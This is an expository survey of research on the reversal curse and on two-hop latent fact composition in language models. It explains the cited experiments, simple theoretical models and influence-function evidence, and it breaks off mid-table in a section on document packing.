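Even within one language, a model may be unable to use a fact when a question presents it in a different order from the training text. A model trained on document A may correctly complete "The Glass Harbour was written by" but fail to say which novel Mira Solen wrote. This is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "X is Y" fails to answer questions that need "Y is X". It mainly affects autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it and include most current language models.

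### Evidence from trained models

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 of these people and after it for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The researchers presented 30 more facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of these sentences and tested it with new wordings. The table gives percent accuracy for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

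| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a model is less likely to reproduce a long description exactly than a name.

Training did not even make the right name more probable than a random name from the training set when the prompt gave a description that had always followed the name. This was true for all four sizes of GPT-3. With only 30 facts, the test could have missed a small effect, but a larger set of 100 facts with 100 paraphrases each also gave 0% accuracy in the reverse order, at least for the smallest model. Varied wording helped models recall facts in the biography experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li, but it did not help here because every paraphrase kept the original order.

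The same GPT-3 models, whatever their size, answered 97% to 100% of the reversed questions correctly when the original fact was in the prompt. They could therefore work out "B is A" from "A is B", but only when the prompt included "A is B".

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son.

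The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 33% covers only pairs GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction, and it counts a question as correct if any of ten attempts was right. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. The likely cause is that most text about a celebrity's parents mentions the celebrity first, but the researchers could not check this in GPT-4's training data.

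Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, tested whether models' answers were consistent when a relation was reversed, even if the answers were wrong. If a model gave Berlin as the capital of Malta, they asked it which country had Berlin as its capital, and the consistent answer was Malta. They also ran the test in the opposite direction. On average, GPT-2 was consistent 2% of the time, two GPT-Neo models about 6%, and various BERT and T5 models 10% to 17%. Adding a paragraph that stated the fact raised the BERT and T5 scores to between 31% and 50%. The scores are low partly because many of the relations have several possible answers in one direction. A city may have several universities, for example.

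The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and called a question reversed if its answer was the entity that came first in the article's text. They counted only facts that a model could complete when given the preceding text of the article. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. It probably avoided the near-total failure seen with invented facts because other documents state many of these facts in the other order.

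Calderon and colleagues argue that models learn the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. They point out that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice, and that letting GPT-5 reason before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. But a multiple-choice question includes the right answer in the prompt. A model that has learned only who wrote The Glass Harbour could recall the author of each listed title and choose the one by Solen. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model writes down possible titles and checks them. Both results are compatible with a model that has learned the fact in only one direction.

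### Evidence from influence functions

Grosse and colleagues independently found the same pattern when they examined which training text influenced a model's answers. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the presidency before Washington. In the larger models, this was true even when the passages differed greatly in wording.

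They tested this with Zorald Pfaff, the invented president of Astrobia. Training sentences that put his name before his office had much less influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" than sentences in the same order as the query. The influence that remained did not change when the researchers deleted the office from the reversed sentence, so it came from the name alone, which becomes a little more probable in any context after the model has trained on it. The results were similar for the invented substance gleem and its ingredients.

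Translation showed a similar effect. For a query that gave an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, the 100 most influential training passages also mostly had the English first. Swapping the languages in these passages reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. In one example based on a highly ranked passage, putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text without any English scored 0.020. Subtracting this from both scores leaves 0.096 and 0.010, so the part that depends on the pairing fell by about a factor of ten.

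Influence functions are local estimates, so Grosse and colleagues warn that a model could still learn to connect the two orders over a full training run. Berglund and colleagues trained models directly, which avoids this limitation, but they only fine-tuned them on small sets of invented facts. The two studies agree despite their different weaknesses, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

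### Why the order matters

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how a model processes a sentence. Given "The Glass Harbour was written by", the model's lower layers combine the words of the title into a representation of the novel. The upper layers then have to produce the next token, "Mira". Training on that token changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the name after the title.

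The reversed question requires the lower layers to represent Mira Solen and the upper layers to produce the title. Lower and upper layers have separate weights, so learning to produce a name after the title does not teach the model what to produce after reading that name. Nothing else in document A trains the model to get from the name to the title, because the model predicted the title before it reached the name.

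Berglund and colleagues add that a training step could, in principle, also store the title in the model's representation of Solen, which would help if a later document included a question about her novels. But the gradient depends only on the current prediction, so it does not prepare the model for that question.

### A worked example with two novels

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that the reversal curse occurs in a very simple model. The model has one layer and reads two tokens, an entity *s* and a relation *r*. It gives each possible answer *y* a score, which, up to a constant factor, is

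$$\text{score}(y\mid s,r)=W_{y,s}+W_{y,r}$$

The matrix *W* has a row for each possible answer and a column for each token the model can read. Ma and colleagues also build in the inverse relation between "wrote" and "written by" by making the numbers for one the negatives of those for the other. The model therefore doesn't have to learn how the two relations are connected, so a failure to learn this can't explain any errors on reversed questions.

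Many matrices would give the right answers in training. According to an earlier result that Ma and colleagues use, long training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that put each right answer ahead by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, tends to be small when the columns repeat the same few patterns.

Suppose the training data states only that The Glass Harbour was written by Solen and that another novel, Winter Ferry, was written by Joss Arden. The smallest matrix is then the following, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions:

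| Possible answer | Reads "Glass Harbour" | Reads "Winter Ferry" | Reads "Solen" | Reads "Arden" | Reads "written by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Harbour | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Winter Ferry | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Solen | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Arden | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To find out who wrote The Glass Harbour, we add the "Glass Harbour" and "written by" columns. Solen scores 9 and every other answer scores −3. To find out what Solen wrote, we take her column and subtract the "written by" column. Both novels score 2 and both authors score −2. The scores correctly favour a novel over an author, but the two novels tie because training never required the model to predict anything from an author's name.

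The theorem gives the same tie for any number of pairs, as long as only one matrix has the smallest norm. The tie matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more likely than a random one.

### Adding sentences that contain no new facts

Ma and colleagues' remedy, the identity bridge, is to add statements that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Mira Solen is Mira Solen". In the simple model, the relation "name" adds nothing to any score. Here is one matrix that gives the right answers for both the original facts and the new statements, this time without multiplying by 12:

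| Possible answer | Reads "Glass Harbour" | Reads "Winter Ferry" | Reads "Solen" | Reads "Arden" | Reads "written by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Harbour | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Winter Ferry | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Solen | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arden | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When we subtract the "written by" column from Solen's column, The Glass Harbour scores 1, Winter Ferry and Solen score 0, and Arden scores −1. The model now answers correctly, although no training statement led from an author to a novel.

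This works because the smallest matrix reuses patterns. The training data requires the "Glass Harbour" column to favour that novel over Winter Ferry and Solen over Arden. The bridge requires Solen's column to favour Solen over Arden. If her column also favours Glass Harbour over Winter Ferry, the two columns are more alike, which lowers part of the norm. The matrix above is slightly larger than the smallest possible one, in which the right novel leads by about 0.44 instead of 1. Ma and colleagues prove that some lead always remains.

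The remedy worked less well in a real language model. The researchers randomly paired 100 husbands with 100 wives and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs in one direction. The model answered almost no reversed questions correctly without the bridge and about 50% with it. Statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, so the researchers used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. The model could learn from this wording that Alice is a wife, but guessing among the 100 wives would be right only 1% of the time.

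Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names and on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. It was close to 100% when each name was a single token but only 10% when each name had three tokens. With different weight decay settings, accuracy was 12% at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Early in training, the model often copied the name from the question, giving Bob as the name of Bob's wife.

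### Order or ignorance of inverse relations

The simple model fails despite having the inverse relation built in. A real model might fail for a different reason, such as not having learned that a father's relation to his son is the inverse of the son's relation to him. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, published in January 2026, Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on paragraphs about invented families. The text gave relations in both directions for some families, but included only statements such as "A is the father of B" for 500 test families.

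The researchers then asked two kinds of question. "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order of the training sentence, naming A and asking for B. "Who is the father of B?" uses the original relation but reverses the order of the names. With suitable amounts of training data, the models correctly answered over 95% of the questions that kept the order, so they had learned the inverse relation. They did far worse when the order was reversed.

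Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed a similar gap. They have no separate inverse for a model to learn, so the order of the names is the most likely cause. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, where the training text used both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". Zhu and colleagues generated their text from a few templates and generally trained each model only once. They did not test whether the gap has the same cause in pretrained models.

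In another experiment with invented families, some models did overcome the reversal curse. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with 206 million parameters on 1,000 families. For half of the families, they left out every statement that led from a child to a parent. They trained three models at each of several weight decay settings. With weight decay below 1.0, all the models failed to name the missing parents. At higher settings, some named nearly all of them correctly, while others still failed.

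In the successful models, the researchers could describe each relation with a table of numbers *M*. The score for a subject *s* and object *o* was

$$f(s,o)=s^{\top}M\,o$$

where *s* and *o* are the model's internal representations of the two people. Swapping the rows and columns of *M* gave the inverse relation, so the same table worked for "husband" and "wife". Kim and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse depends on how a model stores facts and is not an unavoidable result of predicting text from left to right.

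Their task was easier than Berglund and colleagues' in one important way. All ten members of a family shared a middle and last name, and a parent's first name often came after that shared name in other training sentences. A model asked for a child's father could therefore use the shared name to narrow the answer to a few people. Solen's name doesn't help a model narrow down the title of her novel in this way. But narrowing the choice doesn't explain nearly perfect accuracy, so the successful models must have learned something more about the family relations. Both Kim and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found that success depended on weight decay, which suggests that a preference for simpler weights can sometimes lead a model to connect the two directions.

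### Models that fill in hidden words

Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides, and they generate text by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in. The reversal curse affects them less, and the usual explanation is that during training they sometimes have to predict the start of a sentence from its end. If training hides the title in document A, the model has to recover "The Glass Harbour" from "Mira Solen".

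Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. In document A, the hidden title comes before Solen's name, but in "Mira Solen wrote", the missing title comes after it, so the model still has to apply what it learned at one position to the other.

They analysed this in a one-layer model, where Solen's name adds the following amount to the score of the title:

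$$\alpha\,Y_{\text{title},\,\text{name}}$$

Here *Y* measures how strongly the name supports the title, wherever the two appear, and α is the attention from the hidden position to the name. Training on document A with the title hidden increases *Y*, and the reversed question uses the same *Y*. An autoregressive model trained on document A learns only how strongly the title supports the name, which is a separate number.

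To check that learning in one order helps in the other, Jeon and colleagues compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to the numbers that store what the name supports. Let *p* be the model's list of probabilities for the hidden token in each order, and let *e* be a list with 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. The dot product of the two gradients is

$$\alpha_{\text{trained}}\,\alpha_{\text{reversed}}\,(p_{\text{trained}}-e)^{\top}(p_{\text{reversed}}-e)$$

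Both differences are negative for the correct token and positive for all the others, so every product in the sum is positive. A small training step on these numbers in one order therefore also lowers the loss in the other order. How much the loss falls depends on whether the model attends strongly enough to the name when the name comes first.

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order. The diffusion model answered about 97% to 99% of the questions in that order and 34% to 56% in the reverse order, depending on sequence length. An autoregressive model scored almost 100% and 0%, respectively. Changing how the diffusion model represented position changed its reverse accuracy as the theory predicts. Reverse accuracy was 12% and 28% at two sequence lengths when position affected a token's stored content as well as attention, and over 99% when the method only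 added a distance penalty to attention.

Fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on facts in one order also raised the probability of the correct reversed answer, but it stayed lower than in the trained order. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap between the two orders in their diffusion model, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on the model and the task. *DiffER* (2026) attributes the remaining failures partly to names that span several tokens. If training hides only "New" in "New York", the model can restore it from "York" without using the rest of the sentence. The paper proposes hiding whole names, adding more balanced training data and teaching inverse relations directly. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds that editing a fact through one wording may fail to change the reversed answer, even in a model that can predict in both directions.

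### One stored fact or two

A model that can answer in both directions may have stored the fact once, in a form that works both ways, or separately for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence of either. They compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of training that hide words. One was masked prediction, as in BERT. The other gave an autoregressive model a copy of the sentence with words hidden, then had it predict the full sentence, so Solen's name could come before the title the model had to predict.

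Ordinary training gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed questions. The table shows percent accuracy for the other methods. The last column is for training that never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for.

| Facts | Masked prediction | Hidden copy, then full sentence | Answer never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
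| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Reading text on both sides was therefore not enough. The models also needed practice in predicting the right entity.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal states just before it answered the original and reversed questions, and found them far apart. With the hidden-copy method, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that the models behave as if they had stored the two directions as separate entries.

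The distance between the states is weak evidence, because a model about to output "Mira Solen" would probably be in a different state from one about to output "The Glass Harbour" even if it had stored the fact only once. The classifier result is stronger evidence, but it rules out only a simple linear connection, as the researchers acknowledge. The classifier could miss the kind of structure that Kim and colleagues found.

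Jeon and colleagues' theory fits the idea of separate entries, even though it shares a number between word orders. That number measures how strongly the name supports the title, and a separate number measures how strongly the title supports the name. Masked training can improve both because it sometimes hides the title and sometimes the name. If it never hides the title, the model never learns to predict the title from the name, which would explain the zeros in the last column.

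Kim and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with separate entries for each direction, since their successful models used one structure for both. Kim and colleagues trained small models from scratch on closely connected families, while Coda-Forno and colleagues mostly fine-tuned pretrained models on isolated facts, so both accounts could be right about the models they describe.

### Tracing a reversed answer

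A document can state a fact without influencing a model's answer to the reversed question. A human reader can learn from document A which novel Solen wrote, so the document also states the answer to the reversed question. But if an autoregressive model learned the fact only from document A, removing that document from the training data would probably have almost no effect on the model's answer to that question.

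BM25 ignores word order, so it would rank document A highly for both questions. A gradient method should rank document A highly only when the question has the same order as the document. A benchmark that rewards finding documents that state the fact would count a low ranking for the reversed question as an error, even though the method may be right.

When a model does answer the reversed question correctly, the most likely source is text that mentions Solen before the novel. Finding it requires looking at whole documents. A page headed "Mira Solen" may say "The Glass Harbour was written by her in a single winter". The sentence starts with the title, but her name appears earlier in the heading, so the model can learn to predict the title from it. A single page can also state the fact in both orders, as Berglund and colleagues note.

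The model's answer may also be a guess, for instance because The Glass Harbour is a famous title that it gives for many authors. A question about an invented author can test for this and for guesses based on a surname.

Document A could still be the source if the training method supplied the other direction, for example by hiding words. In the example with two novels, the identity bridge also influences the answer. Only document A states who wrote what, but without the bridge sentences the right answer is tied with the wrong one.

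Document A may also influence the answer if the prompt lists several titles or the model reasons in writing first. Tracing only the final answer could miss this influence, because it would have occurred earlier, when the model recalled who wrote The Glass Harbour.

Retraining could test these explanations, but the deletion experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues and of Nadkarni and colleagues removed text that named both entities, regardless of order. A more informative test would remove only the text in which Solen's name comes before the title and, in a separate run, only the text in which the title comes first. If the reversed answer disappears only after the first deletion, the model learned it from text in the same order as the question. If it disappears only after the second, the model somehow reversed a fact it had learned in the other order.

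## Two-hop recall from facts in separate documents

Answering the two-hop question "The author of The Glass Harbour was born in" requires document A, which names Mira Solen as the author, and document B, which gives Tarvik as her birthplace. Solen is the bridge entity. More generally, if a corpus states (*a*, *r*₁, *b*) and (*b*, *r*₂, *c*), then *c* is the answer to the two-hop question (*a*, *r*₁, *r*₂). Both documents present their facts in the order the question requires, so the reversal curse is not an obstacle.

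A model that first writes "The Glass Harbour was written by Mira Solen" has turned the question into two ordinary ones. Latent recall is harder because the model must answer at once. Press and colleagues, in 2023, gave the name "compositionality gap" to the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop answer right} \mid \text{both single facts right})$$

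Several models showed a considerable gap. But a small gap would not prove that a model combines facts, because the model could have learned the answer from a page that mentions both The Glass Harbour and Tarvik.

### Two lookups in one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. It keeps an internal state for every token, and each layer updates these states using its own weights and the states of earlier tokens. While the model is producing one token, information can move up through the layers but not back down. To answer the question about Solen, lower layers would have to map the title to her name before higher layers could map her name to her birthplace.

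In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To read an internal state, the researchers copied it into another prompt, which listed names with short descriptions, and let the model continue. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the state represented him.

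They read the states at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and at the end of the prompt. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge and the answer first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge, at the first entity | Answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
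| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer, as two successive lookups would require. But the researchers could read the bridge in only 46% to 75% of the cases the model answered correctly. In the rest, either the method missed it or the model reached the answer another way.

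Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing from the first entity to the end of the prompt. In one test, they blocked the last token's access to the first entity's state in seven neighbouring layers and checked whether the answer changed. With this test and two others, they detected such information in 78% to 97% of correct cases. Blocking that access would also disrupt a model that recalled "Yoko Ono" directly from "Imagine", so this test alone does not prove two lookups.

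The researchers then examined questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts. The bridge was still readable in 41% to 78% of these cases, so the first lookup had often succeeded. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later than in the correct cases. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average, compared with 8.9. This suggests that the second lookup can fail because the bridge appears too late. If the model can look up Solen's birthplace only before layer 12, it can't do so when her name first emerges in layer 12.

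To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the model again from there, so that it could use the lower layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, so some of these successes could be luck. Copying back a state from an unrelated question would show how many successes occur by chance.

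### Answers that only look composed

Suppose the corpus contains a notice that reads "Tarvik will host a public reading of The Glass Harbour". The notice does not state where Solen was born, but a model could learn from it to produce "Tarvik" after the novel's title. The model would then answer the two-hop question correctly without using document A or B, which researchers call a shortcut.

A model can also answer correctly without combining two facts if a page in its training data states the combined fact outright, or if the answer is so common that a guess is often right. A description can also work like a name. "The 17th US president" appears so often with "Andrew Johnson" that a model may treat the two as the same, which leaves only one fact to look up.

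To filter out shortcuts, Biran and colleagues discarded a question if the model still answered correctly without the first entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). The first test detects guesses of popular answers, and the second detects direct links between the first entity and the answer. Together they removed 10% to 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. A model that had memorised a sentence about the wife of the man who sang "Imagine" could still pass both tests, because neither shortened question resembles that sentence.

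### Tests with invented facts

Invented facts avoid this problem because no earlier document can connect the first entity with the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 chains of two facts: who a person is married to, and the city where that spouse was born. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the single facts, each in 30 wordings, with the two facts of a chain in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243.

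All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Accuracy can miss partial learning, so the researchers also measured the loss on the correct answers for the two open models. It was about the same as the loss on answers taken at random from other questions, so these two models had not become even slightly more likely to give the right city.

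Balesni and colleagues then checked whether the models had stored the facts in the wrong order. If the model stored each fact once, in a random layer, the second fact would be above the first about half the time. With *m* copies of the second fact in random layers, at least one would be above the first with probability

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^m)\,dx=\frac{m}{m+1}$$

where *x* is the depth of the first fact as a fraction of the whole stack. This gives 50% for one copy and 75% for three, so bad ordering alone can't explain accuracy at chance. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second. Accuracy did not improve. Training the model to represent the bridge entity in a middle layer did not help either, because it learned to do this only for the training questions.

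Two changes to the facts did help. The first was to put both facts of a chain in the same document, always with the marriage before the birthplace. Llama 3 8B then answered some two-hop questions immediately. But this may be a shortcut, because "Russ" appears earlier in the document when the model learns to predict "Showing", so it can learn a direct link between them. Such a document also in effect states the combined fact, since a reader could work out from it alone where Russ's spouse was born. Separating the two facts with material about three other chains lowered accuracy, and material about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss stayed better than random.

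The second was to combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked for details it already knew about Scala, such as its creator. Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew about 65% of the real facts. Assuming nearly all its correct answers depended on those, it combined the two facts about 31% of the time when it knew the real one.

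This is strong evidence of composition because no document connects the invented person with Scala's creator. The researchers restricted the model to answers from the test set, so some guesses would have been right. But the model's loss was also well below its loss on shuffled answers, which guessing common answers would not explain. In a few sets, names could have given the model hints. One invented person is called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose Finnish surname may suggest Finland as her country of birth, though a surname gives no such hint about a programming language.

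### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions with answers, but the researchers left 5% of the facts out of those questions, so the models learned these facts only in isolation. The table shows the results on new two-hop questions. "Familiar" facts are those that the two-hop training questions drew on, and the last column gives results for a modified model.

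| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Perfect, after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Familiar | Some improvement, later in training | 97% |
| Familiar | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model could use an isolated fact in the first step but not in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When a model learns to complete "Mira Solen was born in", her name is in the text, so the lower layers can look up the town and the upper layers only have to turn the result into the output. In the two-hop question, her name isn't available until halfway through the layers, so the upper layers have to look up the town, which they never learned to do.

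Two tests support this account. For single facts, the researchers could predict the final internal state from the state at layer 5 with a linear formula, which suggests that the later layers do little more than convert the answer into output. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. In the second test, they trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been getting wrong, although this training included no two-hop questions.

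The looped model applies the same layers twice, so it can look up any fact on the second pass that it can look up on the first. It also did well on natural-language questions based on Wikidata. A GPT-style version answered 79% correctly when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both facts were.

Looping does not always solve the problem. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model on two separate networks of facts, each with 500 entities, but gave it two-hop training questions about only one. It correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about that network and 8.3% of those about the other. The looped model of Zhang and colleagues did much better, possibly because its test was easier. The isolated facts in that test belonged to the same network as the rest, so their entities also appeared in many two-hop training questions.

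After the first pass, Fu and colleagues' model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1, even when its final answer was wrong. The trouble was the form in which it represented the bridge. The second pass worked well with the vector that normally represents a name in the input, but it received a rather different one. The cosine similarity between the two, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, was only about 0.3. The researchers moved the state towards the input vector:

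$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,e_b$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state after the first pass, *e*_b is the rescaled input vector for the entity to which the model assigned the highest probability, and α sets the size of the change. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second network rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5 it approached 100%. The model had stored both facts in layers where it could use them, and it failed only because of how its internal state represented the bridge entity. Being able to read "Solen" in a model's internal state is therefore weak evidence that the model can use her name to find the answer.

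These results also help explain the tests with invented facts. In Balesni and colleagues' test chains, no training question had used the invented spouse as a bridge, so the models had no practice using the second fact as a second step, and they failed. Facts about Scala appear in many contexts in ordinary text, which may give a model that practice. If so, models should fail when a real first fact is followed by a newly taught second fact, but the mixed tests didn't check this because they always put the invented fact first. The small models are also an extreme case, because they received about seven times as many two-hop questions as single facts.

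Tracing the answer about Solen to documents A and B may therefore be incomplete, because the model may also have needed other documents to learn how to use a birthplace as a second step.

### Large models and real facts

Large models can now combine many real facts, but not reliably. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) built questions from chains of one to six Wikidata facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?". It tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models without letting them write out their reasoning, and counted only chains for which a model knew every fact. The models answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, a compositionality gap of 36% to 63%. They correctly answered at most 12% of the questions that required four or more facts.

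The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues replaced the real names with invented ones, so memory could not help, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. Every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly, and at least 94% of those that needed three facts. The models could read the facts from the prompt instead of having to find them in particular layers. But having the information in the prompt isn't always enough. Given a random network as a list of connections, the models named a direct neighbour of a point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

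To limit shortcuts, Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two non-adjacent entities in it, or if an entity's name appeared in the name of an earlier one. These filters do not examine the training text, so the scores could still include shortcuts. For example, many film pages give the director's year of birth, though Wikidata may not link it directly to the film. If shortcuts alone answered 30% of the questions, the formula for separating learning from guessing would reduce a score of 64% to 49%, and a score of 37% to 10%.

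Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, often used a number as the bridge, which reduces this risk. For example, one question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A web page is unlikely to mention both rubidium and the 1937 laureate. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The table shows percent accuracy.

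| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Some questions have shortcuts. One asks for the motto of the 35th US state, and a single page about West Virginia may well give both the motto and the order in which the state joined. The score for Gemini 3 Pro is also less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that showed reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and guessing common answers cannot account for it. Developers have since released stronger models.

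Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were scored on prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, they answered 17% and 46% of the two-hop questions correctly. The filler gives a model more tokens over which to compute, but it does not let the model send "Solen" from a higher layer back to a lower one, because each layer reads only what the layers below it produced for earlier tokens. Filler therefore seems to help with something other than the limited number of layers.

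Smaller models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu tested this in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), using models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters trained on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said only that each of three others was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and all the other models stayed within five points of chance. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter transformers' advantage.

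The same models reported a year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time, so their difficulty was with the extra step. The experiment does not measure the kind of two-hop recall that *ImplicitHop* tested, because the models did not have to recall anything from training. But it suggests that ordinary pretraining at this scale barely teaches a model to combine two facts at once, wherever the facts come from. The models that answered every two-hop question in *ImplicitHop* when the prompt contained the facts had received further training after pretraining.

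### Documents packed together

Documents that are separate in the corpus can end up in the same training sequence, because developers usually join several documents into one sequence to save computation, a practice called packing. If the model can attend across the boundaries between documents, it can use document A while learning to predict document B. This resembles the experiment in which Balesni and colleagues put both facts in one document.

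In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued the training of three small models on Wikipedia articles, packed into training sequences in different ways, and then fine-tuned the models to answer questions that needed more than one article. They packed together articles listed for the same question, including some on a related topic but irrelevant to the answer. The table gives percent accuracy on HotpotQA, one of their two question sets, by the number of articles in each sequence.

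| Model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.6 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 66.2 | 62.6 |

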